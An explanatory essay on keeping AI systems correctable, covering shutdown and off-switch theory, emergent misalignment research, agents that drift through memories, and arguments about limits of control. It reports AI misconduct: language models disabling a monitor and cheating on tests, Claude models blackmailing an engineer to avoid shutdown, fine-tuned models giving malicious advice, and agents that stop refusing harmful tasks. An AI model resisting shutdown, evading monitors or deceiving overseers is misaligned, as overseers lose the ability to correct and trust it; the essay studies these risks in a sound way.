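*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an ideal agent would preserve its goals. The agent has a utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1, and it can replace that function at any time. In the paper's example, an agent is supposed to win at chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command setting its score to 1 whatever happens on the board.

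Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. A score of 1 at every step then adds up to 10. Suppose also that the agent expects to average 0.5 by playing well, which adds up to 5, and would average only 0.1, or 1 in total, if it stopped caring about chess. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent uses whatever utility function it will have at the time. It compares 10 with 5 and enters the command.
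- An ignorant agent uses its present function but doesn't take into account that the command would change its play. It expects 5 either way, so it may enter the command by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and foresees the change in its play. It compares 1 with 5 and leaves its goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent, one that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals, makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function. This holds even if the agent can rewrite itself completely. Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent's design, and a maker who wants it has to build an agent that evaluates changes this way.

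Such an agent also resists people who try to correct a faulty utility function. If the maker intended the function to change as the robot learned what the family values, a realistic robot would also have a reason to modify itself to stop learning, since any later change is a loss by its present values.

The theorem does little to answer Wang's worry. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learning agent can use one fixed rule to choose each action from its whole history, however much its behaviour changes. The robot's quiet evenings could develop without any change to such a rule. The proof also assumes an agent that always finds the best action, which a system with insufficient knowledge and resources can't do.

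Some evidence comes from language models that can edit their own instructions. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes agents that started with different written values and worked on programming problems, with ten runs for each variant. The gap between the highest and lowest of six average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them every round. The revised statements also became longer and more specific to the task. This fits Wang's view that experience can weaken the influence of a starting point. But the experiment compared programming scores, and two agents with similar scores may still have different aims.

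*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that the main words in models' stated values survived repeated self-modification, but warns that this doesn't show that their behaviour stayed the same. The robot could likewise keep the sentence "The grandfather's health comes first" for ten years while changing how it acts on it.

### Trusting the next version

A system that rewrites itself must decide whether to trust the version it is about to create. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called this tiling because it creates a repeating pattern.

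Suppose a robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it plans to install a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The robot can't examine every action the successor will ever take, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the robot must in effect prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

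Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, limits which successors a robot can prove safe. If a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that it is safe to set fire to the house. A consistent robot could still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each successor could then approve only a still weaker one.

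The obstacle arises because the robot requires proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such a robot could install a successor that it considers very likely, but not certain, to be safe. However, small risks can accumulate. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing some safety property, the property would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

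A designer could also limit how much a system can rewrite itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from examples only if a single upper limit applies to the capacity of all the versions it can reach. Capacity means the largest number of cases for which the learner can fit any pattern of answers. Suppose the family corrects the robot twenty times about whom to let in. If its capacity is modest, the robot has to find a rule behind the corrections, which it can also apply to the next visitor. Without a limit, it could expand until it can store the corrections as twenty separate exceptions, which would not help it decide whether to let the next visitor in.

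*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to correction, arguing that edits which improve a system's performance can also make later feedback ineffective. The mathematical guarantee is strict because it has to hold for every possible distribution of cases. Large neural networks often generalise well even though they could memorise their training examples, so a robot without a limit would lose the guarantee but might still generalise well.

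### Designing a machine that accepts correction

If the starting goals may be wrong and the derived ones may drift, the maker needs a robot that lets people correct it. Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for such a system. A corrigible system should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any system it builds or turns into is corrigible too.

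The simplest case to study is a shutdown button. Suppose a robot expects 10 points from an evening's housework, and its maker adds a reward for shutting down when somebody presses a button on the remote control. If the reward is 4, the robot loses 6 points by being stopped, so it has a reason to hide the remote control. If the reward is 15, it has a reason to frighten the family into pressing the button. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the robot's expectations change.

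Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique based on Armstrong's work that keeps adjusting the reward so that the robot expects the same amount whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that such a robot would shut down when asked and would not accept even a small loss in its ordinary work to make a press more or less likely. But it would plan as if nobody would ever press the button, which creates strange incentives. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the robot values watching it at 5. If the robot first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the robot values the toss at 10.

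The method also gives the robot no reason to build obedience into other machines. If it can save one second by leaving the stop function out of a lawnmower's software, it will do so, however dangerous that is.

Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for bad behaviour doesn't solve the problem. A robot that would gain by misleading people but loses points for deception has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer a design in which the incentive to mislead never arises.

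The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad questions how much this shows by describing a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when its owner asks. The dog would rather eat it, but its preferences change once it is asked. If a maker could train a robot to have such conditional preferences, the robot could want to finish the housework and still want to stop when told to.

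### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, formalises his idea of a machine that is uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

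Suppose the robot finds a box of old papers in the attic and considers recycling it. If the papers are rubbish, the family gains 10. If they include the grandmother's letters, it loses 20. The robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The owner knows what is in the box but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The expected values are:

- Recycle at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
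- Switch off: 0.
- Ask first: 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3.

The robot asks because the owner's answer gives it information it needs, so no one had to add a rule about obedience or a reward for being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

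Over the next few years, the robot watches what the family keeps and what it throws away. When it finds another box, it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish:

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Recycle at once | Switch off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | about 9.4 |

The robot now recycles the box without asking. Its goal is the same and nobody has tampered with it, but experience has removed the incentive to ask that its designers relied on. The robot stops asking above a probability of about 0.974, because the harm from the owner's mistakes then outweighs the benefit of the owner's knowledge. If the owner never made mistakes, asking would be worth 9.9 and the robot would continue to ask.

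The flat 5% error rate keeps the arithmetic simple, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If that person wrongly stops 5% of useful actions worth 10 each, asking is still worth only about 9.4 at a probability of 0.99, so the result is the same.

If the robot's probabilities are right, it makes the better choice on average by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automatic car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not have an off switch within the child's reach. But a choice that is better on average can still cause a serious loss more often. The robot that doesn't ask destroys the letters once in 100 boxes, compared with about once in 2,000 for the robot that asks.

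The greater danger is that the robot is sure and wrong. If the true probability were still 0.6, acting at once would be worth −2 on average, and the owner would get no chance to object. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. For example, the maker might have included tidiness and storage space in the list of things a family could value but left out sentiment. The robot would then become more confident with more observation but never learn why the letters matter.

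Designers can't solve this just by keeping the robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example shows that some uncertainty may not be enough, since a robot that is 99% sure is still slightly uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A maker could therefore calculate when a robot would stop asking, but would first have to predict what it will believe after years in a particular house.

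Penalizing the robot for bypassing its owner would work in this example. Even when the robot is certain, acting at once beats asking by only 0.5, so a penalty of 1 would be enough. If the stakes were a hundred times higher, the advantage could reach 50, and the penalty would have to rise too. The penalty would also give the robot a reason to look for actions that the maker had not classed as bypassing the owner. Soares and colleagues saw this problem with penalties in general.

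The game also treats the owner's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists such sources among the conditions that can weaken deference, along with overconfident agents and irrational people. The household robot has plenty of other evidence from ten years of family life.

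### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Two more recent designs try to make a robot accept correction no matter how sure it is. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers a class of situations in which the agent can switch itself off or rewrite its own reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button across that class. The design therefore uses five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

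The weights are far enough apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. Suppose deference has a weight of 10, the task has a weight of 1, and both scores run from −1 to 1. Acting without permission then lowers the total by 20 points, while the task can add at most 2. A robot with these priorities would ask about the box of papers even if it were certain.

The drawback is that the robot in Nayebi's one-step model waits for approval whenever it can. A family that had to approve every plate the robot picked up would soon stop paying attention, but Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer stays vigilant.

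Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the robot has learned its five scores imperfectly. For a single decision, the bound grows in proportion to the errors. For repeated decisions, the bound is much less useful because its conditions can hold only if the robot gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the previous one. The bound then grows more than ninefold with each added round, so it soon rules nothing out unless the errors are extremely small. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent that someone has altered will ever misbehave, so the scores have to stay in place.

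*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts almost any goal into a version that accepts changes. The agent first gets the ability to refuse updates freely, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing them. It then receives a reward for each action based on how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose the robot is on its way to the kitchen and someone may order it to stop. Under its original goal, going straight there and refusing the order is worth 10. Disabling the stop signal first is worth 9 because of the detour, and going straight there but accepting the order is worth 6. After the transformation, going straight there is worth 10 whether or not the robot accepts the order, and accepting adds a bonus of, say, 0.1. The best choice is now to go straight to the kitchen and stop if ordered to.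 The robot receives the reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, so it can't raise that reward by tampering with its goal afterwards.

Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. This would answer Thorstad's complaint that existing solutions to the shutdown problem make agents perform much worse. Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases, but in only 1% when their instructions described the transformed goal. They still cheated about as often as before, which Hudson intended, since the transformation changes how a system responds to correction, not its original goal.

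This design avoids the weakness of the off-switch game because the bonus for accepting an order does not shrink as the robot becomes more confident. But Hudson's robot doesn't have to ask before acting. It could put the grandmother's letters out for recycling, and although it would obey an order to stop, someone would have to notice in time to give one. The proofs also apply to an agent that already has the transformed goal. Hudson gave the language models that goal in their instructions, and suggests that building it into training would make it more robust. Further experiments would have to test this.

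## Control through lifelong experience

A robot's upbringing might determine how it behaves in its tenth year, even if its design can't. Wang took this view in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, predicting that a friendly AI would result mainly from proper education, not proper design.

### Raising a machine

Wang compared the designer of an intelligent machine to a parent. Nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals, and he thought it equally hopeless to demand a machine that is safe from birth. He argued that the intelligence a system gets from its design is morally neutral, and that experience shapes its morality, especially in the early years. He also doubted that anyone could prove a theory of machine education in advance, and expected researchers to learn most of it from young machines, much as many parents learn from their children.

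Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), turned the comparison into an argument. They start from the claim that even the full source code would not let anyone predict the long-term behaviour of a fallible learner in a complex and unknown environment. They also think that people could hardly write down all the knowledge even a child has. The first generally intelligent machine will therefore probably follow a suggestion Turing made in 1950, and begin as a child that knows little but learns quickly. The case for educating such a machine rests on three premises:

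- Early systems are weak. A new machine has only the knowledge and resources that people give it, so it can't yet charm its guards or hide how clever it is.
- Teachers choose what it learns. They can show it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, and it is unlikely to consider using skills that it has never practised.
- People can see dangerous growth in time. No single step leads from harmless to catastrophic, and observers should notice if a machine is rapidly improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare.

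Under this plan, the household robot would spend its first months in a training room. Its teachers would let it learn to cook and comfort a crying child, but keep it off the internet. They would let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with, and use what they saw to improve the next version.

Bieger and colleagues also give reasons why a grown machine might not turn on people. It would have many goals to pursue and might regard people as valuable partners. It would know that it makes mistakes and that a failed rebellion could destroy it. Even looking up how to rebel might expose it, and it could never rule out that a stronger AI was also waiting. They leave out the danger of people misusing the machine.

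Futurism's *Avoiding Ex Machina* describes a similar plan by Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. His systems would grow from a small "seed" of code by making very small, reversible changes to themselves, and would keep a change only if experience supported it. After each stage, teachers would test what the system had understood, then decide whether to go on, teach the stage again or redesign the system. The teachers would therefore have most of the responsibility that programmers usually have.

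Wang never promised that education would make a machine safe, and he conceded that fully controlling a system's experience is practically impossible. A family can choose its robot's lessons, for example, but cannot control everything visitors say in front of it. Education could still give teachers a great deal of influence if the lessons have their intended effects and those effects last.

### Pupils unlike children

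A reader who commented on the dialogue accepted Wang's comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wrote that people are bad at raising children, and that many children become awful adults despite having predictable drives and physical limits, which a machine would lack. A teacher can discourage a child from hitting others because the child usually minds being left out of the next game, but a robot may learn that hitting leads to exclusion without minding the exclusion.

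Other readers defended Wang. One pointed out that the average child grows up to be an average person, not Genghis Khan. Another noted that people can control a machine's upbringing to a degree no parent could imagine. Teachers could give the same lesson to a thousand copies and keep the one that learned it best. But greater control over the lessons doesn't give a machine the drives it lacks. A reader also asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

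A pupil may also behave well only while someone is teaching it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the extreme case a treacherous turn, in which a weak machine cooperates because it would lose a conflict and stops once it would win. Bieger and colleagues answer that a baby-level machine could not manage this. That is plausible for the first months, but the answer stops applying as the machine grows. The teachers would have to know when their pupil had become able to deceive them, and a pupil with that ability could hide it. Steunebrink's tests between stages have the same weakness, particularly if the pupil can tell a test from ordinary life.

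A system that learns from experience may also be taught by the wrong people. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations with young people on Twitter. Users set out to corrupt it, and within a day it was posting racist messages and praise of Hitler. Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst messages were sentences that Tay repeated on request, so learning was not the whole problem, but Microsoft had designed Tay and then let strangers supply the material it learned from.

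Modern language models fit the premises of *Safe Baby AGI* even less well. Bieger and colleagues warned that a machine would suddenly gain vast knowledge once it could both read and access the internet, and they wanted to prevent this. Developers now start with that step. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and its developers teach it how to behave only afterwards. By then it has already read about warfare, fraud and thousands of fictional robots that rebelled. Experiments on such models test whether teachers can predict what a machine will learn from a lesson, though Wang could fairly say that they don't test his proposal, because he wanted to educate a different kind of system.

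### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then showed what they called emergent misalignment, sometimes praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice in reply to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

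The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One group was trained on secure code, and another on the same insecure code, written for users who had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The researchers suggested that the insecure code did less harm when there was an innocent reason for writing it. If a family trains its robot to water down one unpopular neighbour's drinks, the robot might learn that it is the kind of robot that cheats guests, even though the family meant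 the lesson to apply only to that neighbour.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. In a further experiment, the researchers gave a reasoning model no example answers and only rewarded it for being wrong, and it too became misaligned outside the subject it was trained on.

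They then compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Several patterns had grown stronger, including one they called a toxic persona. When they strengthened this pattern in the original model, it gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, their answers became less malicious. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out a character the models had already learned from their earlier training text, which differs from gradually corrupting an innocent child.

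The effect is still strong in newer experiments. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sports. Each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its subject, and between 26.8% and 34.5% were misaligned.

But many models do not consistently become misaligned after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on GPT-4o and twelve open models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code answered "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did so in both training runs, and both were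 very large.

The models usually learned the programming task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs in which an open model became misaligned, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, the model would have kept 75% and 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of too much training. To stop in time, however, developers need a test that detects when a model starts to become misaligned.

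### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Some repairs seem to work quickly. Wang and colleagues gave a misaligned model 200 good examples and then found no misalignment in their tests, though it is harder to establish that none remained in the model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After this, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure training examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. The extra training had clearly helped, but the original model never gave any misaligned answers.

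Mixing harmful and harmless training examples hid the fault in a similar way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model seemed well behaved on general questions. When a user complained of boredom on a road trip, none of its answers were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip. A family that tested its robot only with questions about roast chicken would have missed the fault.

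Dubiński and colleagues re-examined models trained to write insecure code for users with a legitimate purpose, and found that even this apparently harmless training had affected the models' behavior. When a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

These results suggest a less dramatic version of the old worry about pupils who behave only in class. The models had learned to behave differently in different circumstances, and their examiners had tested only some of these. The models need not have been waiting for a chance to rebel. Early stopping has the same limit, because it relies on a test to show when to stop. The education view depends on teachers foreseeing problems, but here they could have done so only by guessing which detail of an old lesson would bring the problem back.

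### Drift towards earlier training

Good lessons can also wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how easily further training returns a model to its earlier behaviour. They compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. If someone pulls on the pair, the stiff spring stretches a little and the soft one stretches a lot. Here the stiff spring is the huge body of pre-training text, the soft one is the much smaller set of lessons in good behaviour, and the pull is any later training. Their theoretical result has roughly this form:

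size of pre-training data × shift away from it ≈ size of safety data × shift away from it

If a model has seen a thousand times as much ordinary text as safety training, a small disturbance should move it about a thousand times as far from its safety training as from the text. Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limitation of this derivation is its assumption about how the data are distributed.

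They tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and vice versa. Training the later copy on the earlier copy's answers was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the remaining error, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 versus 0.1721 in one case).

The second experiment is more worrying for teachers. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the pattern to a stronger pull back towards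 the model's stable starting point, because more safety training takes the model further from it. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar with insecure code. The models that behaved best at first deteriorated most, though they warn that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers deliberately trained them on unsafe examples. The experiments therefore don't show that a well-trained model will turn bad if left alone. But they suggest that a little more good training will not always make a model more secure. The results also fit Wang's emphasis on early experience, although a language model's early experience consists of whatever text its developers could collect.

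### Agents that learn from their own memories

The household robot would learn by keeping notes on its days, as many AI agents now do, and would not normally go back for more training. An agent here is a model that can carry out tasks with tools, such as a web browser. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reports that agents can change through stored memories, tools, skills and routines even when their weights are fixed.

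In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks, some from browsing the web and others from a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Harmful web tasks, before memories | After | Harmful household tasks, before memories | After |
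|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

All seven models became less safe on every test. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, to rule out that longer instructions alone had distracted the models. With these instructions, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, almost the same as before it had any memories.

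The memories did harm because they were all of completed tasks. A robot that remembers only the hundred times it lit the stove successfully has no example of declining, so when someone asks it to light the stove under a pile of curtains, its experience favours going ahead. More memories made the agents less safe, and none of the models recovered by itself. When the researchers let the agents remember past refusals, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests.

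Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from ratings. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to please customers. The test used only ten questions at a time, so the exact timing means little, but a household robot could learn a similar lesson if children thanked it most warmly for sweets.

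In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let a programming agent collect strategies from its own work for three rounds. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They then told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, which raised the share to 66.9%. The teachers regained some influence, but the agent remained much less cautious than at the start.

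Agents that make their own tools run the further risk of reusing them unsafely. The researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary file archive, for which it could write a small program, and then an archive that might contain a trap. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, because the program was faulty or because they used a sound program carelessly. When Shao and colleagues let a group of agents improve its own working routine on programming problems, the group's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new routine generated several answers and picked the best, and the most detailed answer was sometimes the most harmful.

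Such changes are hard to undo selectively. Suppose the robot remembers that people who ring at six are family, writes a routine for opening the door at six, and shares it with the robot next door. Deleting the memory leaves the routine in place on both robots. Chen and colleagues point out that one success is enough to show that an attack works, but a repair has to cover every place where the old influence could return. They found little evidence about such repairs, or about how agents behave once they start learning again.

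### Teaching the reasons

Most of the lessons so far were examples of what to do. Parents also explain why, and there is now some evidence that this helps with language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) addresses a fault in the company's Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, a model with a strong goal could act unethically to achieve it, such as by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

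The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. The actions were the same in both sets, so the explanations seem to account for most of the further drop.

Less direct training was more efficient. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant faced no dilemma itself, and the conversations did not resemble the tests, but training on them matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written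 principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

This bears on the weakness that Dubiński and colleagues found. A model that has practised only the right response to one kind of test may pass that test and fail elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests improved results on those tests but not on a broader set of checks, while training on the advice conversations improved both. They also think that a model falls back on its pre-training where its safety training leaves gaps, which would explain why it sometimes acted like an AI in a science-fiction story. So they trained a model on documents about their principles and on new stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

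The gains also lasted through further training in which the model learned from rewards. That is encouraging, but this training was also aimed at making the model harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the gains would last through training that encouraged harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI also said that its current models did not fully meet the new description and that it was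 exploring new training methods to help them absorb the principles into their behaviour. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in hard cases. This complaint is serious if Kutasov and colleagues are right about the importance of good explanations.

Companies can give such lessons before they release a model, which makes them part of its initial design, but its later experience can still counteract them. Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude model that became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' household test was Sonnet 4.5, which was released before Opus 4.5. An obvious next experiment would be to give a newer model the same memories of harmless housework and test whether it still leaves the stove off when turning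 it on would be unsafe.

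## How much control is possible

Yampolskiy's largest claim is that people can never fully control advanced AI. Experiments on existing models can't establish this, because someone might later find a better method, so he looks for proofs. He quotes Yudkowsky, who noticed that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out, given certain axioms, or only that the speaker can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had always meant the latter. Yampolskiy also cites expert opinions, which vary widely. One writer he quotes puts the chance of success at about 80% for a narrow kind of alignment, while another gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving a harder version within twenty years.

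### An order nobody can follow

Yampolskiy tries to show that none of his four types of control can guarantee both safety and control. Under explicit control, a machine takes commands literally, so he imagines ordering it to "Disobey!" The machine fails to follow the order whether it obeys or disobeys, because obeying requires it to disobey. He models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's use of self-reference in mathematical logic. He distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that is merely unachievable, such as to draw a four-sided triangle, because following "Disobey!" violates it.

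The argument works against a machine that must obey every order anyone can put into words, but it doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent, or even on its being a machine. A sergeant could shout "Disobey!" at a recruit, and nobody would conclude that the army had lost control of him. The household robot could reply that the order makes no sense, much as a calculator shows an error when someone divides by zero. The family would lose nothing, since nothing the robot did could have satisfied them. The paradox rules out explicit control only in its absolute form, so a maker could still promise a robot that follows every order with a consistent meaning.

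Yampolskiy argues against delegated control, where the machine decides, by discussing Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He objects that the machine would be serving a distant, improved successor to present humanity, made up of people who don't exist and who might want things that people today would hate, perhaps even an end to having children. He concludes that present humanity would be neither in control nor safe.

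The loss of control follows almost by definition, but safety need not be lost with it. It seems that an adviser can share the values of the people it advises and still be very useful, although Yampolskiy argues that an ideal adviser must have different values for that. For example, a family lost on a mountain can use a guide who wants exactly what they want, to get down before dark, and who also knows the path.

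He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes that give up some control for some safety and guarantee neither. A graph shows control falling as capability rises, but he doesn't derive the curve, so this part is closer to a forecast than a proof.

Far simpler devices also cannot provide complete certainty. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby on controllers that respond only to errors, as a thermostat does. A thermostat detects an open window only because the room has cooled, so if it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information about the window and could not correct for it. Millions of thermostats keep houses comfortable even though their control is imperfect.

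Ashby and Roger Conant proved in 1970 that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and so can't control it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and a merely good one can often manage with a model of the parts that matter for control. A rider, for example, needs to know what frightens the horse but doesn't need to know how it digests hay. This reply is weaker if the machine is much cleverer than its controllers and works against them, because they may not know which parts matter.

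### A checker for every program

The proofs from computer science concern prediction. Some programs halt, such as one that counts down from ten, while others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a story about a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author writes that she will look herself up in the catalogue and do the opposite, so the entry for her book will be false either way.

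In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program does. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print the letter X or harm anyone.

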